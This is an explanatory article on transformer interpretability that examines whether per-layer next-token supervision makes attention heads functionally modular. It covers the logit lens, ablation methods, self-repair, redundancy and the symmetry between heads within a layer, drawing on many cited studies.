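# Supervising intermediate layers to obtain functionally modular attention heads in transformers

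## Attention heads, layer losses and functional modularity

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one position in a text to another. Developers normally train the whole stack only on how well its final output predicts the next word. This training objective does not specify which head should perform which function. There is a small body of research on whether extra training signals, applied inside the network, can give particular heads particular functions.

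If one small group of heads handled capitalization and nothing else, an engineer could predict the effect of switching that group off, and could strengthen or weaken that behavior without retraining the model. This is often not possible in ordinary transformers. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, starts from the observation that removing a head identified as critical for capitalization may barely change the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, caution more generally that locating and causally testing a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behavior.

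### From a sentence to a prediction

An example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. A decoder transformer, which produces text from left to right, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the five words here is one token, the network looks up five vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, and adds information about the token's position to each.

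From then on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. After layer ℓ the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds to it remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

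Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Until some head brings it there, the vector at "cabinet" contains nothing about "keys". A head uses three learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. It divides these scores by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, to keep them in a manageable range. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head forms the sum of the values with those weights. For all positions at once, with later positions masked out, this gives

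head = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Suppose the scaled scores at "cabinet" are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1 for the five words. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.08, 0.56, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.21, so more than half of what the head copies comes from "keys". If the value vector for "keys" encodes that the noun is plural, the head copies that information to the last position. Another learned matrix maps the result to the full width of the stream, and the head adds it in. The original transformer of 2017 had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers in a stream of 512. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual intuition for having several heads, which is that each might attend to the context for a different purpose, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

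A feed-forward block follows the heads. It is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately, and it might use the information that a subject is plural to make plural verbs more likely. Attention and feed-forward blocks alternate through a dozen to a hundred layers, and a rescaling step called layer normalization precedes each block.

At the top, the output projection multiplies the last vector by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. If that token is "are" and its probability was 0.2, the loss is 1.61. With a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Training then computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change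 the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A head in this scheme gets its gradient only through its effect on the final scores. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. If two heads in one layer can supply the plural signal, later layers receive only the sum, so the final loss is the same whether one head contributes all of the signal or each contributes half. Other pressures in training may still favor one arrangement.

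### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Since all layers add to the same vector, one can apply the output projection before the top of the stack. This is the logit lens, a technique from 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

where W_U is the matrix of the output projection. The formula amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. Applied to "The keys to the cabinet", it might show "is" in the lead at layer 5 and "are" only from layer 9 on.

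In GPT-2, the intermediate predictions approach the final one fairly steadily. The lens works badly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top prediction in more than half of the layers is often just the input token. Their "tuned lens" fixes much of this by learning a linear correction for each layer and applying it before the output projection. The improvement from such a simple correction suggests that the earlier layers already contained the information in a different format. The ordinary loss is computed only from the last layer's vector, so earlier layers can use any encoding that later layers can convert.

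Per-layer supervision removes this freedom. Kerce applies layer normalization and the output projection at every layer, which is exactly the logit lens that other researchers use for measurement, and adds a next-token loss on each result to the usual loss at the top. Because this trains the model to produce readable early predictions, they are expected, and they are weak evidence about its heads because the lens decodes the whole residual stream, to which every head and feed-forward block up to that depth has contributed. Barez and colleagues add the more general caution that later layers may or may not use the information the lens recovers.

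### Attention maps and ablation

A head's attention weights show where it attends but not what it copies, so they are not enough to identify its function. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are entirely separable, since different matrices govern them. For example, a map that shows "cabinet" attending to "keys" looks like a map of subject-verb agreement, but the head could be copying the fact that "keys" is plural, that keys are made of metal, or that the word came second in the sentence. Later layers might also not use whatever the head copied.

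Experiments support the worry. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights very different from the learned ones could lead to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the most attended tokens often made little difference. Attention maps remain useful for forming hypotheses, but researchers have to intervene to test those hypotheses.

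The standard intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, running the model again, and measuring how far the model's performance drops. There are several ways to remove a head's contribution, and they measure slightly different things. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output on another, randomly chosen input. If that input were "The key to the cabinets", the head's output would look normal but carry information about that phrase instead of the current input.

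A head's output can be split into a constant part, its average, and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation only the second. Suppose a head adds 100 to some coordinate of the residual stream whatever the text. Later layers will have adapted to that constant, so zeroing the head could do great harm even though it conveys nothing about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this argument, which it credits to Neel Nanda, to justify mean ablation. In that paper, replacing the outputs of all first-layer heads in a small model with their means raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so what those heads passed on depended little on the input.

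Zeroing can also push later components into conditions that never occurred in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the disturbance rather than the missing function. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive and had to keep more components to preserve performance when using it. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another.

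The choice of ablation method sometimes makes very little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their importance to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6% on GSM8K and 60.2% on arithmetic, while replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3% and 55.4%. Such agreement on one model does not carry over to others, and Kerce reports ablations by zeroing. A small effect needs careful interpretation under any of the methods, because later components can compensate for the missing head during the same run.

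### What functional modularity means

A head, or a small group of heads, is functionally modular when three conditions hold. The function is localized, meaning that identifiable heads carry it out. The heads are necessary, so the model does the task worse without them. They are also selective, so other tasks do not depend on them. A localized function does not guarantee that its heads are necessary, since a second group may carry the same signal, and even necessary heads are not selective if the model relies on them for every task.

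The tables below show invented results for two models. Each model has a head group A, which an analyst linked to subject-verb agreement, and a head group B, linked to copying names from earlier in the text. Both models start at 80% accuracy on both tasks, and the entries give the change in percentage points after ablation.

A modular model:

| Heads ablated | Agreement | Name copying |
|---|---|---|
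| Group A | −60 | −1 |
| Group B | −2 | −56 |

A model that is not modular:

| Heads ablated | Agreement | Name copying |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −31 | −29 |
| Group B | −1 | −2 |

In the modular model, the large drops lie on the table's diagonal. In the other model, group A matters similarly for both tasks, and group B matters for neither. Name copying may not depend on a fixed set of heads in that model, or other heads may duplicate what group B does. The table alone cannot distinguish these cases.

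Barez and colleagues turn necessity and selectivity (they say "specificity") into scores. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears with the component:

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation) / (performance before)

For group A and agreement, this gives 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 in the modular model and 1 − 49/80 = 0.39 in the other. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the target task divided by the sum of the effect sizes on all tested tasks, including the target. With two tasks, 0.5 means no selectivity. Group A scores 60/61, or 0.98, in the modular model and 31/60, or 0.52, in the other. Neither measure is enough on its own. A group whose removal lowers performance on one task by 2 points and doesn't affect the other has a perfect selectivity of 1, but is almost useless for controlling the model. Selectivity also depends on which other tasks the tester includes. The survey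 recommends also ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

Removing the five Llama heads roughly halved performance on two kinds of mathematics but lowered performance on general tasks by only 1.0%. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and hardly changed arithmetic performance. This is good evidence that the five heads are necessary for mathematics and selective for it as a whole, but not that they are selective for one kind of mathematics over another. Llama's developers had added no special loss to produce this selectivity, so showing that a training method makes heads modular requires a comparison with a model trained without it.

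These tests are still needed when a network's parts are wired separately, because those parts may not correspond to functions. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a loss that pushed their components into clusters with few connections between them. The circuits (the subsets of components and connections that carry out each task) became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialized by task than before.

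### Four ways to supervise the inside of the network

Researchers have tried four kinds of training signal. Per-layer supervision applies a next-token prediction loss at each layer. Attention-pattern supervision penalizes a chosen head when its attention weights stray from prescribed positions. Causal training assigns a head a role, replaces the head's activation with the one from a different input (an interchange intervention), and penalizes the model if the output does not change as it should for that role. Gradient routing masks gradients so that chosen training data updates only chosen parts of the network.

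Per-layer supervision is the least specific of these, since it does not single out a head. Its target applies to the running sum in the residual stream, so the argument about two heads that share a plural signal holds at every layer as well as at the top. If modular heads appear under such a loss, they must come from the training dynamics, because the target does not require them.

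## Head specialization and redundancy in ordinarily trained models

Heads often specialize without any training loss applied to the inner layers, as the five mathematics heads in Llama did. In other ordinary models, researchers have found heads that attend to the previous word, link verbs to their objects, or check one box of a Sudoku grid. Ablating such a head sometimes causes the damage expected from its apparent role, but sometimes causes almost none, either because another head carries the same information or because later layers compensate for the ablation.

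### Recognizable roles and removable heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate from English into Russian, German or French. They focused on the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the word just before or after the current one.

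Grammatical relations often hold between neighboring words, so a head that always attends to the next word will find many of them by accident. To count as syntactic, a head therefore had to find the related word at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. In one English-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. For finding a noun's adjective, the figures were 74% and 72%, so position explains nearly all of that head's success. Each model also had one first-layer head that tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

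To see which heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The full English-Russian model scored about 30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, it scored 0.15 points lower. The penalty removed the positional and syntactic heads last.

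The other 38 heads may have been doing useful work before they were pruned. The encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from those that disappeared. Voita and colleagues observed that functions "drifted" and that some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. They had frozen the decoder, which writes the translation, so that functions could not move there. The experiment shows that ten heads are enough after further training, not that the original model used only ten. The extra heads also seem to help during training, since models trained from scratch with the reduced numbers of heads usually translated worse than the pruned models.

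Single heads are often dispensable even under ablation without retraining, which avoids the problem of drift. Michel and colleagues (2019) found that one can ablate individual heads without a significant loss of performance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests that self-repair may be part of the reason.

### Ablating heads with a suspected role

"Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that carry information from the modifier to the noun in two models from the Pythia suite, a series of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. The smaller model has 14 million parameters and 24 heads, and the larger has 410 million parameters and 384 heads. They measured the distances between each model's vectors for "lamb" in pairs of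 sentences. These distances explained 15% of the variation in human judgments of relatedness for the smaller model and 52% for the larger one.

Two heads in layer 3 of the small model attended strongly to the modifier, and their attention to it changed during training roughly in step with the model's score. When a stress test changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of", so it had mostly been attending to the previous word. In a second stress test, where the disambiguating word was a verb, neither head attended to it reliably. Several heads in the larger model passed both tests.

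Rivière and Trott then set the query and key matrices of the suspected heads to zero, which stops a head from choosing positions by their content. As a baseline, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In the small model, the share of the original score that remained was 21 percentage points lower after ablating the suspected heads than after the baseline ablations. In the larger model, the difference averaged less than one point, and there was none in the layer with the best score. The larger model's suspected heads therefore had the smaller measurable effect, although their attention patterns were more general. Rivière and Trott suspect that heads in the larger model have overlapping functions, since it has 16 times as many, but self-repair could produce the same result. They did not test whether the suspected heads behave the same way on unambiguous phrases such as "marinated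 pork", so the heads' selectivity is unknown.

A model trained on puzzles gives much clearer results. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions written as sequences of moves. They used the ordinary next-token loss, and the model solved 97.5% of new grids. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit exactly once. Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one such region or to a group of three, and they lower the scores of digits that are already there. Removing one of these heads should therefore raise the scores of illegal moves in its own region and leave other regions alone. The researchers tested this by mean ablation on three heads, using a region of the same type as a control:

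| Head | Its region | Change in illegal-move logits, own region | Change in control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

Raising an illegal move's logit by 1.426 makes the move about four times as likely relative to one whose logit stays the same. Applying the selectivity score of Barez and colleagues to the sizes of these changes gives about 0.9 for all three heads, where 0.5 would mean no selectivity. The heads therefore specialized cleanly without any layer losses in training.

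Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only three heads, all with clear attention patterns, and measured the scores of illegal moves rather than the number of grids solved, so the model may not need these heads to finish a puzzle. Heads and regions also do not match one to one, since several heads share some regions. Sudoku may encourage this specialization because its rules divide into regions that can be checked separately, while language has few divisions that sharp.

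### Direct and total effects

An ablation result becomes more informative when one separates what a component adds to the output itself from what it does through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, make this separation with definitions from causal inference. Let y be the logit of the token that the model normally predicts, a the component's normal output, ã its replacement, and M(a) or M(ã) the outputs of the later components when they respond to one or the other. Then

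total effect = y(ã, M(ã)) − y(a, M(a))

direct effect = y(ã, M(a)) − y(a, M(a))

indirect effect = y(a, M(ã)) − y(a, M(a))

Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, because all later components run again on the changed residual stream. Holding those later components at their outputs from the normal run isolates the direct effect, because only the ablated component's own addition to the stream changes. Applying the logit lens to that addition gives nearly the same number if the final normalization keeps its original scale.

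McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating an attention layer did less damage than removing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation also deprives later components of information they use. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They applied resample ablation to whole attention layers rather than single heads. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the original answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

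Late feed-forward blocks also contributed. They normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer no longer promoted that token. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that adds 2 points to the correct answer's logit would seem to add only 0.6 in an ablation test. Earlier researchers had proposed that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model's developers had not used dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

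### Self-repair after the loss of one head

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement for individual heads, using ordinary text rather than selected factual prompts. They define self-repair as the total effect of ablating a head on the correct token's logit minus the direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of models from several families.

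The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable loss. On some tokens there was hardly any repair, and on others the model did better without the head. An average such as the 70% above can hide this variation. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that some basic types of head, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, do not seem to be repaired. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

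Some of the repair comes from the layer normalization before the output projection, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains grows a little:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded to the head's removal.

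Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalization, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as an upper figure for the share of self-repair. They advise readers to treat it as a rough indication. The effect of normalization also depends on the ablation method. For one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Kerce's claim that per-layer supervision removes self-repair rests on zero ablation.

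Another part of the repair comes from later neurons that normally cancel part of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose final feed-forward block has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

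Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of fixed opposition explains self-repair in general. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much a later component contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise abruptly. They found nearly straight lines,

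contribution = constant + γλ

with a negative slope γ for components that oppose the signal. Their main task asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contribution at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The authors had chosen these components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments. That is far below 30%, but they measured different components on a different task.

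This still counts as self-repair in the sense used here, because the later components change their output during the same forward pass. But if the argument is right, most self-repair does not require a mechanism for detecting damage, and a training method could reduce it just by producing fewer components that oppose one another.

### Telling redundancy from self-repair

In the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, two heads A and B are redundant if both copy the plural signal in the normal run and either copy is enough to produce "are". In self-repair, B is in a later layer and copies the signal only when A does not. Heads in the same layer can be redundant, but they cannot repair each other because they work independently.

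Ablating head A while holding head B at its output from the normal run shows whether B was already supplying the same signal or had to change its output to replace A. In the first case the signal remains, while in the second, holding B fixed prevents the repair. Ablating both heads together does not separate the two cases, since the model fails in either.

| Intervention | Redundancy | Self-repair |
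|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | Small loss | Small loss |
| Ablate B | Small loss | Small loss |
| Ablate A and B | Large loss | Large loss |
| Ablate A, hold B at its normal output | Small loss | Large loss |

If the test held all later components fixed, they would keep whatever they had computed from A's signal in the normal run, so the test would miss the harm of losing that signal.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and three heads known as name movers help write that name to the output. The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, because other heads compensated. To find those heads, the researchers measured the effect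 of ablating each remaining head with and without the name movers in place, then ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was without them. This ranking scored 0.94 at recovering eight backup heads known from earlier work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

Growth of this kind could also come from redundancy, since a duplicate matters more once the original is gone. The stronger evidence for self-repair is that when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply. These heads are "backups" only in relation to this task, however. Rushing and Nanda note that the heads sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation.

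The response can build up gradually as heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup heads contributed more. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model is already predicting, lost almost all of their suppression. When the researchers cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so their full response must depend on changes that reach them by other routes.

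If ablations do more damage in a supervised model than in its control, the supervised model's heads may duplicate each other less, its later layers may compensate less, or both. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Compensation during training

Functions can also move between heads while a model is still learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to forming an induction head in small Pythia models, then retrained the models with those samples removed or repeated. Removing up to 10% of the samples in this way delayed the head's formation and repeating them sped it up, but the heads eventually reached a similar strength in both cases. Removing or repeating random samples did not change the timing in this way.

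The side effects differed by model size. Chen and colleagues scored each head by how much attention it paid to the token it should copy. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and the head stopped behaving like an induction head, while others became stronger. They present this as a preliminary observation and leave its explanation open.

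Unlike self-repair, such a shift changes the weights, and ablating heads in the finished model would not reveal it. If it is common in larger models, a training signal that pushes a function out of one head may just move it to another. Anyone supervising a chosen head would then also have to check the rest of the model.

### The head as the unit of analysis

All of these experiments treat a head as one thing with one job, and this may be the wrong level of description. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divide a head's weight matrices by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simpler ones:

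W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has one input direction and one output direction, and σ sets its strength. Because the directions are perpendicular to one another, different terms can in principle perform separate computations. In a head of GPT-2 small that contributes to the name task, one direction responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones. Another gives positive values to names (3.52 on average) and negative values to action words such as "went" (−4.44). A third picks out names wherever they occur.

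The researchers also trained masks that switched off as many directions as possible across the whole model. With about 9% of the directions left on, accuracy on the name task was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about comparing numbers, the reduced model matched the full one exactly in only 33% of cases. The researchers labeled individual directions mostly by the tokens that activate them, and they acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. They tested only GPT-2 small.

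If they are right, ablating a whole head removes several computations at once. A head could then fail a selectivity test even though each computation inside it serves a single task, so testing whole heads might understate how modular the model is. Heads are still easier to supervise, because an engineer can pick one before training and attach a loss to it, whereas the singular directions change with the weights and acquire their roles only as the model learns.

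## What a next-token loss at every layer asks of the heads

Per-layer supervision aims to produce heads with clean roles more reliably than ordinary training does. The loss formula partly determines what this can achieve, because it sets which heads the added losses reach and whether they can treat one head differently from another.

### Which losses reach which heads

Let CE_ℓ be the cross-entropy of the prediction read from layer ℓ. For a model whose layers are numbered from 0 to L − 1, the training loss that Kerce uses is

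loss = CE_(L−1) + λ (w_0 CE_0 + w_1 CE_1 + … + w_(L−2) CE_(L−2))

The number λ sets the overall strength of the added losses, and the weight w_ℓ scales the loss at layer ℓ. Kerce's model has six layers, with λ = 0.1 and w_ℓ = (ℓ + 1)/6, so deeper layers have larger weights. The loss at layer 0 has a coefficient of 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.017, compared with 1 for the loss on the final output.

The prediction at layer ℓ depends on the residual stream at that depth, which contains contributions only from layers up to ℓ. Changing a weight in a later layer cannot change this prediction, so the loss at layer ℓ has zero gradient for that weight. In the six-layer model, the weights θ_k of layer k therefore receive

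gradient for θ_k = ∂CE_5/∂θ_k + λ (w_k ∂CE_k/∂θ_k + … + w_4 ∂CE_4/∂θ_k)

and for layer 5 the bracket is empty. Adding up the coefficients gives these totals:

| Layer | Coefficient of its own loss | Total for all losses that reach its heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 1.233 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 1.150 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 1.083 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The heads in layer 5 get no added loss, so only the final loss trains them directly, as in a control model. Per-layer supervision can still change them indirectly, mainly by changing the residual stream they read. It can also have a smaller effect through the output projection, which Kerce shares across all layers and ties to the token embeddings. The same matrix therefore turns tokens into vectors at the bottom of the model and vectors into scores at every layer, and all six losses train it. These indirect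 effects matter a great deal here because all the heads Kerce ablated are in layer 5.

The totals in the table are loss weights, not gradient sizes. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose p is 0.05 at layer 0 and 0.80 at the top. The gradients have sizes 0.95 and 0.20 before weighting, and 0.016 and 0.20 after multiplying by the loss coefficients. The weighted gradient at the layer 0 logit is therefore about 8% as large as the one at the final logit, although the layer 0 loss coefficient is under 2% as large. How much of either gradient reaches a given weight depends on everything between that weight and the logit. Gradients from different losses can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

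The optimizer makes the totals even less informative. Kerce trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a gradient that is 25% larger throughout training produces nearly the same update. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, saw this effect after scaling the gradient of one part of a matrix to make it learn faster. Under AdamW, the distances moved by the scaled and unscaled parts differed by only about 10⁻⁹. The added losses therefore matter only where they push a weight in a different direction from the final loss, or at a different time.

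### Why the loss cannot assign a role to a particular head

If o_1, …, o_H are the vectors that a layer's heads add to the residual stream, every loss depends on them only through their sum

a = o_1 + o_2 + … + o_H

and so the gradient with respect to each o_i is the same vector, ∂loss/∂a. All heads in the layer get the same error signal at their outputs, and they develop differently only because their own weights differ. Extra losses at other depths change this signal, but it remains the same for every head in the layer.

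Two heads in a layer can therefore trade places without affecting the loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), a paper on combining separately trained models, shows this explicitly. Swapping the two heads' query, key, value and output matrices only reorders the terms in the sum of head outputs, so the layer's output does not change. This leaves the residual stream above the layer and the prediction at every layer unchanged.

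Suppose a trained model handles capitalization in head 2 of some layer and pronoun gender in head 4. Swapping these two heads leaves the loss at every layer unchanged. Random initialization treats the heads of a layer alike, so the swapped starting weights were just as likely as the actual ones, and training from them would have produced the swapped model. Capitalization was therefore equally likely to end up in any head of that layer. A researcher has to find the responsible head after training, and knowing its number doesn't help find the head that handles capitalization in another model, unless the two models started from the same random weights.

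The exchange has to involve whole heads. For two heads with four coordinates each, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates. Of these, 39,168 mix coordinates from different heads, which does not in general preserve the layer's function. In a numerical check with four heads, exchanging whole heads left a summary computed from the layer's weights unchanged to within 10⁻¹⁶. Exchanging one coordinate between heads changed both the summary and the attention output.

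Each head has its own softmax, so it can attend in only one pattern at a time. If agreement and capitalization require attention to different words, a single head cannot handle both well at the same position, and giving them separate heads lowers the loss. A next-token loss, whether at one layer or at all of them, can therefore favor specialization, but it cannot favor a particular choice of which head performs which function.

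It also cannot always distinguish one specialized head from two that share the work, as in the example of the plural signal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the general formula, in which two heads with the same attention pattern divide one head's output in any proportion α:

head(output strength 1) = head(output strength α) + head(output strength 1 − α)

If a layer has a spare head, two heads can split the same signal between them, with the first contributing a share α and the second the rest. The loss at every layer is the same for any α, but ablating the first head removes only that share of the signal. Weight decay can favor using one head, because it shrinks all weights and so penalizes a second copy of the same query and key matrices. The split also depends on the random initialization and the path gradient descent takes from it.

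### Gradient starvation

Kerce's argument that layer losses should produce modular heads concerns this path. It starts from gradient starvation, in which frequent features in the training data slow the learning of rarer ones. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which gives an example using pictures of cats and dogs, altered so that light intensity indicated which animal was shown. The network did not learn the other differences between cats and dogs, although they were still in the pictures.

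The cause is the error term p − 1. Once a network gets an example right using one feature, p is close to 1 and the example contributes almost no gradient, so there is little left to drive the learning of a second feature. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. They considered a network with a binary classification task and two coupled features of unequal strength, and assumed that the network is so wide that one can treat it as linear in its parameters. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

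dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

which means that making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one. They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made it possible to separate them by their horizontal position alone, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not change that.

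Kerce extends the idea from features to layers. In Kerce's account, features learned early dominate the loss, and later layers develop redundant backup pathways instead of functions of their own. Layers can also leave errors for later ones to correct, so several layers end up doing similar work. A separate loss at each depth is meant to prevent this by directly training every layer to improve the prediction.

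The step from starvation to backups is the weak part of the argument. Pezeshki and colleagues studied different features competing within a classifier, not copies of one feature in different layers or heads, and they proposed penalizing large output scores as the remedy. When the features are copies, starvation seems to make backups less likely to form. Suppose head A learns to copy the plural signal in "The keys to the cabinet" and raises the probability of "are" from 0.2 to 0.9. The error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so head B gets only an eighth of the original training signal to learn the same thing.

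### Fewer backups or more

One can also argue that layer losses should increase redundancy. Suppose a head in layer 3 has learned to supply the plural signal. In a control model, the final loss on this sentence is now low, so it does little to train the heads in layer 1 to supply the signal too. In a supervised model, the predictions at layers 1 and 2 are still wrong, so their losses train the heads in layer 1 to supply the signal as well, and layers 1 and 3 both carry it, at least for a time.

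What happens to the copy in layer 3 depends on the rest of training. The signal from layer 1 stays in the residual stream, so layer 3 no longer has to add it, but no term in the loss penalizes repeating it. If "are" and "is" are the only plausible words and the logit of "are" is higher by a margin m, the cross-entropy is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 2 from layer 1 gives a loss of 0.127. If layer 3 adds another 2, the loss falls to 0.018, so the second copy helps a little. With both copies, the probability of "are" is 0.98, and ablating the head in layer 1 only lowers it to 0.88. An experimenter would see this small effect and correctly conclude that the model is redundant.

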